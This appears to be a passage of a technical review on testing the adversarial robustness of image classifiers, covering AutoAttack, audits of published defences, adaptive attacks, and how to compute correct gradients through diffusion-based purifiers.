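Besides problems of scale, a margin loss can suffer from what Guo and colleagues call imbalanced gradients, as described in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing with an accompanying software package. A margin has two terms, and if the gradient of one is much larger than the other's, the attack follows the larger one and moves in a poor direction. Talluri reports that an attack Guo and colleagues designed to address this problem beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

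### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two existing attacks that search differently. The settings are the same for every model.

| Part | What it looks for | What it uses | Amount of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | The highest loss within the limit ε | Gradients | One run of 100 iterations |
| APGD with targeted DLR | The highest loss for each target class, within ε | Gradients | Nine target classes, 100 iterations each |
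| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that alters the prediction | Gradients | Nine target classes, 100 iterations each |
| Square Attack | A misclassified image within ε | Output scores only | 5,000 queries |

FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and the target class as if it were flat near the current image and moves towards it. It succeeds if its final change to the image is no larger than ε. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. It never uses a gradient, so it still works on a model whose gradients are useless.

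The targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leaves out 990 per image on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein chose targeted attacks because they were usually stronger. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted DLR on 35 of 36 models. The largest difference was on a defence by Kim and Wang, where accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The comparison slightly favours the targeted attack, because it had nine runs while the untargeted one had five restarts. On MNIST the untargeted version was usually a little stronger, but Square Attack was stronger than both.

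AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. Athalye and colleagues had already recommended scoring attacks image by image instead of reporting the attack with the best average. If one attack breaks images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another breaks images 41 to 90, each alone leaves a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they leave 10%.

Combining attacks gains much less on most real models, because the attacks tend to break the same images. On a network from Rice and colleagues, targeted DLR alone left 53.43% of images correctly classified and the whole ensemble left 53.42%, a difference of one image in 10,000. The ensemble helped more on one of two defences by Wang and Zhang, where targeted DLR left 29.73%, FAB left 29.10%, and the ensemble left 26.93%. More importantly, a diverse ensemble protects against the complete failure of one attack, which happened several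 times when Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to audit published defences.

### The 2020 audit

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same image. The models came from recent defence papers, and 43 of them were designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks. For all but one model, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those.

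The exception was a defence by Qin and colleagues, which had a robust accuracy of 52.84% under AutoAttack and a published figure of 52.81%. Qin and colleagues had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. For 28 of the 49 models, the audited and published figures differed by less than five percentage points. The original tests of these models were a little too weak, and most of the models kept much of their claimed robustness.

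The large reductions changed the ranking of defences. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the two highest published robust accuracies were 68.7%, from Zhang and Xu, and 66.9%, from Wang and Zhang. AutoAttack reduced these to 36.45% and 26.93%, which placed the two models 17th and 22nd of 25. Both scored below the older network from Mądry and colleagues, which had 44.04%. The most robust models all used some form of adversarial training.

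One row of the results isolates the effect of the loss. Pang and colleagues (2020) had proposed a replacement for cross-entropy in training, and their network without adversarial training had an accuracy of 93.52% on unaltered images. With the same step rule, APGD reduced its accuracy to 89.48% using cross-entropy and to 0.00% using targeted DLR. Targeting explains very little of this difference, because untargeted DLR reduced accuracy to 0.49%. Square Attack reduced it to 35.82%, far lower than APGD with cross-entropy, even though Square Attack doesn't use gradients. APGD with cross-entropy alone would not have refuted the original claim of 31.4% accuracy under attack.

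The row for Xiao and colleagues (2020) shows a different failure. Their defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. If a layer's outputs are 0.90, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10 and k is 2, the layer passes on 0.90, 0.80, 0 and 0. If a slight change to the image lowers the second output to 0.78, the layer passes on 0.90, 0, 0.79 and 0 instead. Such switches throughout the network make its predictions jump. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the defence is designed to destroy the gradient information that an attack needs. No choice of loss fully fixes this. APGD left accuracy at 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR, and FAB broke no images. Square Attack left it at 20.44%, the lowest figure for any single attack, and the full ensemble left it at 18.50%, compared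 with a published figure of 52.4%.

Each attack in AutoAttack performed badly on at least one model. For each attack, the table gives the largest gap between its result and that of the strongest single attack on the same model.

| Part | Model | Robust accuracy under this part | Robust accuracy under the strongest part | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Pang and colleagues (2020) | 89.48% | 0.00% | 89.48 |
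| APGD with targeted DLR | Xiao and colleagues | 32.34% | 20.44% | 11.90 |
| Targeted FAB | Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 20.44% | 58.84 |
| Square Attack | Pang and colleagues (2019) | 88.55% | 0.01% | 88.54 |

Croce and Hein put Square Attack's worst failure at 70 points, which is correct for their main set of models, but an additional model in their appendix has the larger gap shown here. Targeted DLR was the most dependable attack in the ensemble. Used alone, it would have lowered the published figure for 45 of the 49 models, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. On MNIST, though, Square Attack lowered the published figure for all nine models and was usually the strongest attack.

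The audit does not give a reliable failure rate for defences in general, because some authors did not reply to Croce and Hein or could not provide their models or code, and those defences may have been better or worse than the ones tested. Croce and Hein had to retrain a few models, including the one from Chan and colleagues, from published code. A low score for a retrained copy is weaker evidence against the original. Some papers had also measured robust accuracy on only part of the test set, so a difference of a few tenths of a point may come from the choice of images. These limitations cannot explain a fall of 30 points on a network that its designers supplied.

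An audit can also greatly overestimate robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 18.50%, which was enough to refute the published claim. When Croce and Hein then gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, robust accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, less than half the AutoAttack figure.

### AutoAttack as the current standard

Croce and Hein's test, AutoAttack, became the basis of the public leaderboard RobustBench. In early April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. Its designers used 300 million synthetic images in training. On CIFAR-100, the leader had a robust accuracy of 42.67% and an accuracy of 75.22% on unaltered images. The best CIFAR-10 model in the 2020 audit had a robust accuracy of 59.53% and now ranks 36th. Since the test has stayed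 the same, the 14-point increase on CIFAR-10 is probably real progress, at least against attacks of this kind.

The leading CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, as do the newest of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel (2026) took from it for *VanillaBench*. This may mean that progress has slowed, or only that fewer researchers submit models. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found that on CIFAR-10 the robust models were on average 12 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model. He took the robust accuracies directly from AutoAttack, which he describes as widely accepted.

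Other recent papers treat AutoAttack the same way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes an add-on for robust networks, calls it "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark". Habibi and colleagues describe it as the common test for deterministic CIFAR classifiers. Talluri validates a faster screening measure by checking that it ranks models in nearly the same order as AutoAttack.

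Some papers report an AutoAttack figure without running the whole test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB because it was too weak against the models in that study, and uses only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on the leaderboard. Leaving out an attack can raise the measured robust accuracy but never lower it. FAB was the strongest single attack against a few of the defences in the 2020 audit, so its weakness against one group of models does not reliably predict how it will perform against another.

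### The dispute over fixed and adaptive tests

The main objection to AutoAttack is that no fixed test can replace an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues argued this in 2019, before AutoAttack existed. Researchers develop and tune attacks on existing defences, so even an attack with a strong record may work badly against a new defence at its default settings. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to testing a model on data not used in training. By this analogy, a fixed public attack is like a test set that everyone has already seen. Designers can adjust a defence until it does well against AutoAttack, perhaps without realising that they have only hidden its weaknesses.

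The most detailed evidence comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas. Almost all of the original papers included some form of adaptive attack, a practice that was nearly unknown in 2017. The team still circumvented all 13 defences, reducing their accuracy substantially below what the papers had claimed. Before submitting their own paper, they contacted the designers of every defence. One group did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

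The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some designers left a preprocessing step out of the attack although they could have included it. Others chose a loss that was a poor guide to success, so even maximising it perfectly might not have produced an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and they regard inconsistent losses as a deeper problem than losses that are merely hard to optimise.

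AutoAttack cannot handle some of these problems. For example, several defences try to detect and reject adversarial images. An attack that only looks for a wrong label may produce an image that fools the classifier but sets off the detector. Tramèr and colleagues often defeated such systems by choosing an ordinary image from another class and searching for a permitted change that gave the attacked image similar internal features. Both the classifier and the detector then tended to treat the attacked image like the ordinary one.

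A weak attack can also harm training. Many designers claimed that combining their defence with adversarial training was stronger than using either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the defence prevents the training attack from finding adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude from these cases that no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The first claim follows from their results, but 13 cases are too few to establish the second. Later programs have automated part of the work by searching through combinations of known losses and gradient approximations. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes an automatic attack that adjusts its search to each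 model. It gave lower robust accuracies than earlier attacks on nearly 50 defences, using about a tenth of the iterations. But such programs select from existing methods, and a new type of defence may need a new one.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and never claimed it was the strongest possible attack. Their audit is a good argument for having such a test, because it found 13 published claims that were wrong by more than ten points, which a quick automatic test would have revealed before publication. In September 2021, they added automatic checks that warn the tester when the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient.

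*RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard of the same name, says that adaptive evaluations are valuable but take a great deal of time and can't follow a standard procedure. It argues that a fixed test can be accurate without them if the leaderboard restricts which models it accepts. Models must have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input and not run an optimisation procedure for each input. These conditions exclude many of the designs that defeat standard attacks. The paper also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, to discourage designers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack. The leaderboard lists both the AutoAttack figure and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated, and ranks models by the lower of the two.

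The two columns allow a rough test of both positions. They are identical for 82 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench and differ by less than 0.4 points for another 12. This suggests that AutoAttack is fairly accurate for conventional adversarially trained networks, although identical figures may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack. Of the four models with larger gaps, one is k-winners-take-all, now at 7.40%, and the other three each add a component to a robust network. The table shows these three and a similar model for CIFAR-100. MeanSparse is an operation that designers insert into a network after training, and a neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation.

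| Test data | Added component | Original network, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Every component improved robust accuracy by one to five points when tested with AutoAttack alone, but every modified network scored below the original after an attack that took the component into account. AutoAttack therefore ranked these defences wrongly as well as overestimating them. The leaderboard marks the AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable for the neural ODE model and for k-winners-take-all, but not for the three MeanSparse models, so its warnings are useful but incomplete. The corrected figures are also easy to overlook.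 Bunzel, for example, names the first MeanSparse network as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%.

On this evidence, Tramèr and colleagues are right that a new kind of component needs its own attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), on attacks against deployed multimodal systems, describes the cycle of new defences and successful adaptive attacks as ongoing. However, the corrected figures in the table did not require a new search algorithm, because APGD found the adversarial examples missed earlier once the testers changed how they obtained its gradient. For MeanSparse, they ran both versions of APGD and replaced the inserted operation with a simpler function on the backward pass (BPDA). For the neural ODE model, they computed APGD examples on the original network and transferred them to the modified one.

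## How an attack's gradient passes through a generator and a classifier

At each step, APGD needs the loss and its gradient with respect to the image. Its step-size rule works the same way whether the target is one network or several, so a tester can attack a purifier g and a classifier c together by keeping APGD as it is and supplying the pipeline's loss and gradient. Choosing the loss is easy once the threat model is clear, but calculating its gradient is harder.

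### Two objectives with the same limit

A classifier-only attack looks for the image z that maximises

L(c(z), y), subject to d(x, z) ≤ ε.

An end-to-end attack looks for the image z that maximises

L(c(g(z)), y), subject to d(x, z) ≤ ε.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) uses the end-to-end objective against diffusion purifiers. The limit ε applies only to the image that the attacker submits, so the attack is still allowed if the generator then changes that image by far more than ε.

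Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, call the classifier-only attack "preprocessor-blind". They treat it as a transfer attack because the attacker computes the change on the classifier c alone, then uses it against the full pipeline, c(g(x)). They consider it the weakest of the attacks they tried. PGD reduced their unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 95.80% to 0.00%, but with their purifier in front, accuracy under the classifier-only attack was 80.24%. From that figure alone, we can't tell whether the pipeline is robust or the attacker optimised the wrong function.

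The two attacks follow different gradients. Write u = g(x) for the purified image. By the chain rule, the end-to-end gradient is

∇ₓL(c(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(c(u), y).

J(x) is the Jacobian of g, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output value i changes as input value j changes. The other factor is the gradient of the classifier's loss, taken at the purified image. Multiplying this gradient by the transposed Jacobian converts it from a direction at the classifier's input into one at the pipeline's input. For a CIFAR-10 image, the Jacobian has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million entries, but backpropagation computes the product without building the table.

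A classifier-only attack leaves out the Jacobian and takes the classifier's gradient at x instead of at g(x).

### A worked example

Suppose an image has only two values and the classifier computes a score s(u) = u₁ + 3u₂ for a wrong answer. The attacker wants to raise this score and can change the image by at most ε in ℓ2 distance. The generator keeps the first value and sets the second to zero, so g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0).

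The classifier's gradient is (1, 3), which has length √10. A classifier-only attack moves the image the full allowed distance ε in that direction, a change of ε · (1, 3)/√10, or about (0.32ε, 0.95ε). On the classifier alone, this would raise the score by √10 · ε, about 3.16ε. The generator removes the second component of this change, so the final score rises by only 0.32ε.

For the end-to-end attack, the Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and multiplying its transpose by (1, 3) gives (1, 0). The attack changes the image by (ε, 0) and raises the final score by ε, more than three times as much with the same budget.

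When the generator and the score are both linear, the ratio of the classifier-only attack's result to the end-to-end attack's result is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's gradient and the end-to-end gradient, which is 1/√10 here. If the gradients are at right angles, the classifier-only attack has no effect on the final score. If the angle is larger, the attack lowers the score instead of raising it.

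The two attacks differ in this example because the limit is on ℓ2 distance. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each value can change by up to ε regardless of the other, so changing the erased value would leave just as much room to change the other value, and both attacks would raise the score by ε. The attacks can still differ under an ℓ∞ limit if the generator mixes values. If g(x) = (x₁ − x₂, 0), a classifier-only attack raises both values by ε, and the two increases cancel. The end-to-end attack raises the first value and lowers the second, which raises the score by 2ε.

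### How classifier-only testing can err both ways

If the system with the original generator gives a wrong answer once the score rises by more than 0.5ε, the classifier-only attack fails because it raises the score by only 0.32ε. The end-to-end attack raises it by ε and succeeds, so a tester who runs only the classifier-only attack would wrongly count the image as robust.

Now suppose the threshold is 2ε. An attacker can fool the classifier on its own by raising its score by 3.16ε, but the pipeline is safe because no permitted input raises the final score by more than ε. The change that fools c needs a large second value, which this generator never produces. A tester who attacks c without g would therefore report a weakness that the pipeline doesn't have. Sending the finished image through the whole system avoids this mistake but doesn't fix the first one.

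The generator can also introduce new weaknesses. If it multiplied the first value by 10 before erasing the second, the end-to-end attack would gain 10ε, about three times what any change of size ε can do to the classifier alone. Proving that c resists all changes of size ε would not show that the pipeline does, because the generator can enlarge a change before it reaches c. Something similar could happen in a real purifier if a small change to the input caused the denoising steps to restore a different object.

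### Where the attacker makes the change

A limit of ε is hard to interpret unless the tester also states where in the pipeline it applies. An attacker who could change the generator's output image g(x) by ε would gain 3.16ε in the worked example, because nothing after the generator erases the second value. This attack would require access to the inside of the system, and it would measure how robust c is around g(x), not how robust the pipeline is around x.

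Some generators build a picture from a latent code, a list of numbers that describes the picture in compressed form. Changing the code by ε may change the picture by much more or much less, depending on the generator. There may also be no input within ε of x that leads to the new code. A search over latent codes can show what a generator can produce, but it breaks the pipeline only if the tester finds a permitted input with the same effect.

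In a diffusion purifier, the noisy image √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise plays a similar role. For fixed noise, changing the input by δ changes the noisy image by √a · δ. A tester who searches over noisy images must therefore keep the changes within √a · ε to respect the original limit. The tester may not change the noise, because the defender draws new noise for each image.

A tester can also measure a loss on intermediate images while changing only the input x, within ε. Kang and colleagues do this because a gradient may shrink as it passes back through a long process. If it shrinks by 10% at each of 100 steps, only about 0.003% of it remains. To the usual classification loss they add one that compares two images at the same noise level, one from the noising phase and one from the denoising phase. The attack tries to increase the difference between them so that the purifier restores the picture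 badly.

### Five ways to obtain the gradient

DiffPure's standard setting on CIFAR-10 uses 100 denoising steps, and each step runs a large network. If v_0 is the noisy image and v_k is the image after step k, then v_100 = g(x). The backward calculation starts with the classifier's gradient at v_100, multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian of step 100, then by that of step 99, and so on down to step 1. A final multiplication by √a accounts for the noising. Each Jacobian multiplication needs the values the network computed in that step, and storing them takes a lot of memory.

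| Method | What the gradient describes | Memory | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct backpropagation | The real pipeline | Grows with the number of denoising steps | Rounding only |
| Checkpointing | The real pipeline | One denoising step, plus the stored images | Recomputed steps that differ from the originals |
| Adjoint method | A continuous process that the steps approximate | Constant | The numerical solver |
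| Surrogate | A purifier with fewer steps | Grows with the smaller number of steps | Differences between the two purifiers |
| BPDA with the identity | The classifier at the purified image | The classifier only | No account of how the purifier reacts to its input |

Direct backpropagation stores every intermediate value from every step and gives the exact gradient for the noise drawn in that run. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tried it on a purifier that cleans an image in up to 1,500 small, noisy steps. With a single CIFAR-10 image, the calculation exceeded GPU memory beyond 150 steps. Kang and colleagues found that an earlier direct implementation could not handle a 30-step diffusion purifier with batches of 16 images.

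Checkpointing, which is unrelated to APGD's checkpoints, stores only the image after each denoising step. During the backward pass, the program reruns step k from the stored image v_(k−1), calculates that step's contribution to the gradient, and discards the intermediate values before moving to step k−1. It applies the same chain rule, so the gradient is exact as long as the rerun step matches the original.

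Du and colleagues and Kang and colleagues both describe memory use as constant in the number of steps. It does grow slightly, because an image is stored at each step, but 100 CIFAR-10 images in single precision take only about 1.2 megabytes. Every step runs twice, so the calculation is slower. In Du and colleagues' test, it took about twice as long as direct backpropagation.

Even with checkpointing, these attacks are slow. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) report that computing one CIFAR-10 gradient, averaged over ten purification runs, took about 17 seconds on a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. At that rate, 100 attack iterations take about 28 minutes per image.

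Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to test DiffPure. They model denoising with a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous change with a random component. Solving a second equation in the opposite direction recovers the earlier images and the gradient together, so the program doesn't have to store the images or the network's internal values. They state that the gradient is close to its true value if the solver's numerical error is small.

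That condition can fail because a solver's backward steps don't exactly undo its forward steps. Suppose each forward step adds 10% to a value. A backward step under the same simple rule subtracts 10%, so one step forward and one back turn 1 into 1.1 and then into 0.99. After 100 steps each way, only 37% of the original value remains. Real denoising steps make smaller changes, but the recovered images can still drift away from the ones the purifier produced, and the gradient is then computed for the wrong images. The method also needs a continuous process, so, as Kang and colleagues point out, it doesn't apply to purifiers defined as a fixed series of discrete steps.

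Lee and Kim proposed the surrogate, which works because a diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. A tester might replace 100 denoising steps with 10 and backpropagate directly through those. The resulting gradient is exact for the shorter purifier but only approximates the gradient of the full one. After the attack, the tester runs the resulting image through the full purifier, so the attack counts as successful only if it works on the real pipeline.

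Lee and Kim recommend direct backpropagation when memory allows it, and the surrogate rather than the adjoint method when it doesn't. Checkpointing has since removed most of the memory problem, so speed is now the main reason to use a surrogate. Kassis and colleagues think speed matters little because attackers can prepare their images in advance. Speed matters more to a tester with thousands of images to attack.

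BPDA replaces the purifier on the backward pass with a simpler function, usually the identity. The attacker takes the classifier's gradient at the purifier's output, g(x), and applies it directly to x, so the attack needs no derivatives of the purifier. This works well for an operation such as rounding, whose output stays close to its input.

An attack depends on how the purifier reacts to small changes, so the resemblance between g(x) and x isn't enough to justify replacing the purifier with the identity. Two functions can agree on every clean image and still react differently to a small change. Suppose, in the worked example, that the second value is 0 in every clean image. The generator then returns every clean image unchanged, just as the identity would, but BPDA still follows the direction (1, 3) and gains only 0.32ε, exactly as the classifier-only attack does.

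Yoon and colleagues also tried variants that use some information about the purifier. One moves the image partly along the classifier's gradient and partly in the direction the purifier would move it, aiming to find an adversarial image that the purifier would barely alter. This still relies on a guess about how the purifier will behave, whereas the end-to-end gradient measures it.

### Faults in the code

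Exact methods can give wrong gradients if the code has errors. Kassis and colleagues claim to have found problems in all earlier implementations of checkpointing for diffusion purifiers, and they describe five.

The denoising network needs to know the current noise level, which the program tracks as a time that falls in small steps. A widely used library stores this time in one numerical format, but the code that repeats the steps to compute the gradient may use another. The two formats round differently, so a repeated step can run at a slightly different time from the original. Kassis and colleagues measured the effect on one CIFAR-10 image by comparing gradients with and without a correction. At DiffPure's usual setting, the difference between the two gradients was as large as the correct gradient, a relative error of 100%.

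A relative error of 100% doesn't show that the faulty gradient was almost at right angles to the correct one, as they take it to mean. A gradient of the correct length at an angle of 60 degrees to the correct one would have the same relative error. So would a gradient in the right direction but twice as long, which would do no harm to an ℓ∞ attack because the attack uses only the signs. A large relative error is a good reason to correct the code, but only the attack's success rate can show how much damage the fault did.

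Another fault is failing to reproduce the random noise. This matters little in plain DiffPure, because each step adds its noise to the result of a calculation on the previous image, and an added term does not affect the derivative. It can matter when later calculations use the noise differently. Kassis and colleagues therefore record how the program generated the noise and replay it during the backward pass. They also found that the graphics software sometimes used a different routine when it repeated a step. This caused a relative error of only about 0.007%, and forcing the software to use the same routine each time removed it.

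Missing guidance gradients are a more serious problem. Some purifiers, such as GDMP, compare the partly cleaned image with the original input at each step and pull it back towards that input to preserve the picture's content. The input x therefore affects the result both as the starting point of the denoising and again at every step. If step k produces v_k = h_k(v_(k−1), x), the complete gradient is the sum of the contribution through the starting point and one contribution for each later appearance of x. Code written for unguided purifiers computes only the contribution through the starting point.

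The pull towards the input is usually the gradient of the distance between the two images. Differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software doesn't track unless the programmer requests them. In a 36-step run of GDMP on one image, ignoring guidance produced a relative error above 10,000 in the gradient, so the missing contributions must have nearly cancelled the one the code included. MimicDiffusion, another purifier, starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. If the code ignores guidance there, it can't trace the output back to the input, and the attack gets no usable gradient.

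When a surrogate is used properly, the forward and backward calculations both use its larger steps. According to Kassis and colleagues, the published code of DiffHammer, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, instead runs the purifier forwards in small steps and stores the images, then calculates the gradient as if larger steps had produced them. The resulting gradient is correct for neither the small-step process nor the large-step one.

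The last fault is averaging the gradient over too few runs of the purifier, typically 10 to 20 in earlier work. On the one image Kassis and colleagues examined, the averages became steadily more consistent up to about 64 runs and changed little after that.

A tester can check for most of these faults. Kassis and colleagues confirmed that each repeated step reproduced the stored image exactly. This check catches errors in time and noise, but it would not catch a missing guidance route, because the images can match perfectly even when the software leaves out one way the input affects them. Du and colleagues compared the finished gradients with exact ones, and the two agreed to within about one part in a million. If the purifier is short enough for direct backpropagation, a comparison like this can also reveal a missing route, as long as the direct calculation includes it.

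### The theorem that the attack steers the generator

Defenders of diffusion purifiers argue that the generator has learnt what clean images look like, so it will return a clean image whatever the attacker does. Kassis and colleagues claim to refute this with a theorem. According to their theorem, an attack that follows the averaged end-to-end gradient optimises the whole denoising process, changing the parameters of the generator's network so that it produces images the classifier gets wrong. They conclude that the attack targets the generator, not the classifier.

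The proof writes the same quantity in two ways. Let q(u | x) be the probability density of the purified image u for a given input x, and let e(u) be the probability that the classifier assigns to wrong answers on u. The attacker wants to increase the average of e(u) over the purifier's random runs:

Q(x) = ∫ e(u) · q(u | x) du.

For any particular u, the classifier's answer does not depend on x. If the functions are smooth enough to exchange the derivative and the integral, the gradient is

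∇Q(x) = ∫ e(u) · ∇ₓq(u | x) du.

In this form, the attack works only by changing how likely different purified images are. Kassis and colleagues apply the same argument to the whole sequence of images during denoising, not just the last one.

The proof then separates the randomness from the input by writing the purified image as g(x, n), where n stands for all the random noise. The distribution of n does not depend on x, so

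∇Q(x) = average over n of ∇ₓ e(g(x, n)).

An attacker can estimate the gradient by running the purifier several times, calculating an end-to-end gradient on each run and averaging the results. More runs make the estimate more accurate.

This mathematics is sound, but it supports much less than the theorem's wording suggests. Kassis and colleagues write the generator's parameters as a function of x, but the parameters stay fixed after training, and only the series of images that the network receives depends on x. In their proof sketch, they acknowledge that the attack does not explicitly modify the parameters. The contrast between attacking the generator and attacking the classifier doesn't hold either. By the chain rule, the formula with the average over n contains the classifier's gradient. It gives the same vector as the formula that seems to involve only the generator, and both would be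 zero if the classifier ignored its input.

The proof applies the chain rule to a single run, then extends the result to the average over random runs. That second step was already the reason for averaging gradients against randomised defences (EOT). The proof does not show that the attack succeeds. It uses no property of diffusion models except smoothness, so it also holds for a generator that returns the same picture for every input, where the gradient is zero and the attack achieves nothing.

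A perfect purifier gives a less trivial counterexample. Suppose only two clean images exist, A and B, which are equally common and belong to different classes. A diffusion model that had learnt this distribution perfectly would add noise to a suspect image and then restore A or B, more often the nearer one. An attacker who starts from A and can move by at most ε in ℓ2 distance can make B the more frequent result only if A and B are less than 2ε apart. If they are further apart, the purifier still restores A in most runs, even though the smoothness condition holds and the attacker's gradients can be exact.

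Kassis and colleagues may well be right that attacks exploit the errors of real diffusion models. Their theorem at least explains why nobody should treat a purifier as a fixed barrier. The distribution of its outputs depends on its input, so an attacker can influence it. Experiments are needed to measure how much influence a change of size ε gives.

Kassis and colleagues also use the theorem to argue that specialised additions, such as the intermediate loss in DiffAttack, are unnecessary once the gradients are correct, but the theorem doesn't establish this either. A correct gradient gives the best direction for a very small step, but a long series of such steps may not end at the best image. The choice of loss can decide the outcome even without a purifier, as it did for some of the classifiers in Croce and Hein's audit.

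## Re-evaluations of purify-then-classify systems

Testers measure how much a poor gradient weakens an attack by repeating the attack with a better gradient while keeping the purifier, the classifier and ε fixed. Researchers have tested purifiers this way since 2018, and robust accuracy has usually fallen, in several cases to less than half of the earlier figure.

### Defense-GAN and the 2022 audit

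Defense-GAN, a 2018 defence by Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, uses a generative adversarial network, which turns a latent code into a picture. For each incoming image, the defence searches for the code whose picture is closest to that image and gives the picture to the classifier. Athalye and colleagues found that the generator could produce pictures that looked like the original digit but fooled the classifier. A perfect search would have returned these pictures unchanged, so submitting them would have broken the defence completely, but the real search didn't reliably preserve them. Athalye and colleagues then turned to BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of the MNIST images they attacked, making Defense-GAN the one defence they broke only partly.

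That result is now mainly of historical interest. It concerned small images of digits, and later work on diffusion purifiers found BPDA to be a weak attack, so the remaining 55% accuracy may be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to the defence.

In 2022, Croce, Gowal and colleagues audited a broader group of systems in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. These defences do extra computation on each input, for example to purify it or adjust the network. None substantially improved on the ordinary robust network it was built on, and some made that network weaker. DiffPure appeared the same year, and its designers followed part of the audit's checklist.

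### How DiffPure earned its original score

DiffPure, a purifier trained without any adversarial examples, seemed to outperform adversarial training. Nie and colleagues placed it in front of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier and measured 70.64% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, compared with 65.24% on the same images for the best adversarially trained network of that size without extra training data. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, DiffPure with a standard classifier reached 40.93%, compared with 37.89% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design.

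Their test was careful by the standards of the time. They used only 512 randomly chosen images because each attack took a lot of computation. They computed gradients with the adjoint method and averaged them over 20 runs. They ran both the standard version of AutoAttack and the version for randomised models, and reported the lower result.

They also made three checks on the gradients:

- They made the solver's steps ten times smaller, and robust accuracy barely changed.
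- They applied the adjoint method to a simple case with a known gradient, in which each "image" was a single number drawn from a normal distribution. The error shrank as the steps got smaller.
- They ran the gradient-free Square Attack. It left 85.42% robust accuracy, well above 70.64%, and they took this as direct evidence that gradient masking was not a problem.

In hindsight, none of these checks could have settled the matter. Robust accuracy can stay the same whether the gradients are consistently good or consistently bad. For a normal distribution, the ideal denoising rule is a simple linear formula, whereas DiffPure runs a deep network on 3,072 values. Square Attack's weaker result shows only that the adjoint gradients were more useful than a blind search, and a better gradient could still have been far more useful than either. This illustrates the problem that Popovic and colleagues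 described with relying on such checks.

### Lee and Kim's comparison

Lee and Kim tested five defences on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They report using 512 images, 200 PGD iterations and gradients averaged over 20 runs. They backpropagated directly where memory allowed and used the surrogate elsewhere.

| Defence | Earlier way of obtaining the gradient | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with direct or surrogate gradients |
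|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Purifier of Yoon and colleagues | BPDA | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18% | 0.00% |
| SODEF | Adjoint method | 57.76% | 49.28% |

The DiffPure result is the most informative because Lee and Kim used PGD with averaged gradients in both cases and changed only how they computed the gradient. The results differed by 27.54 points, while repeated runs varied by about one point. BPDA was an even weaker attack than the adjoint method, leaving DiffPure at 81.45%.

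GDMP lost more than two thirds of its apparent robustness. Its true robust accuracy may be even lower if, as Kassis and colleagues claim, earlier attack code did not account for GDMP's guidance.

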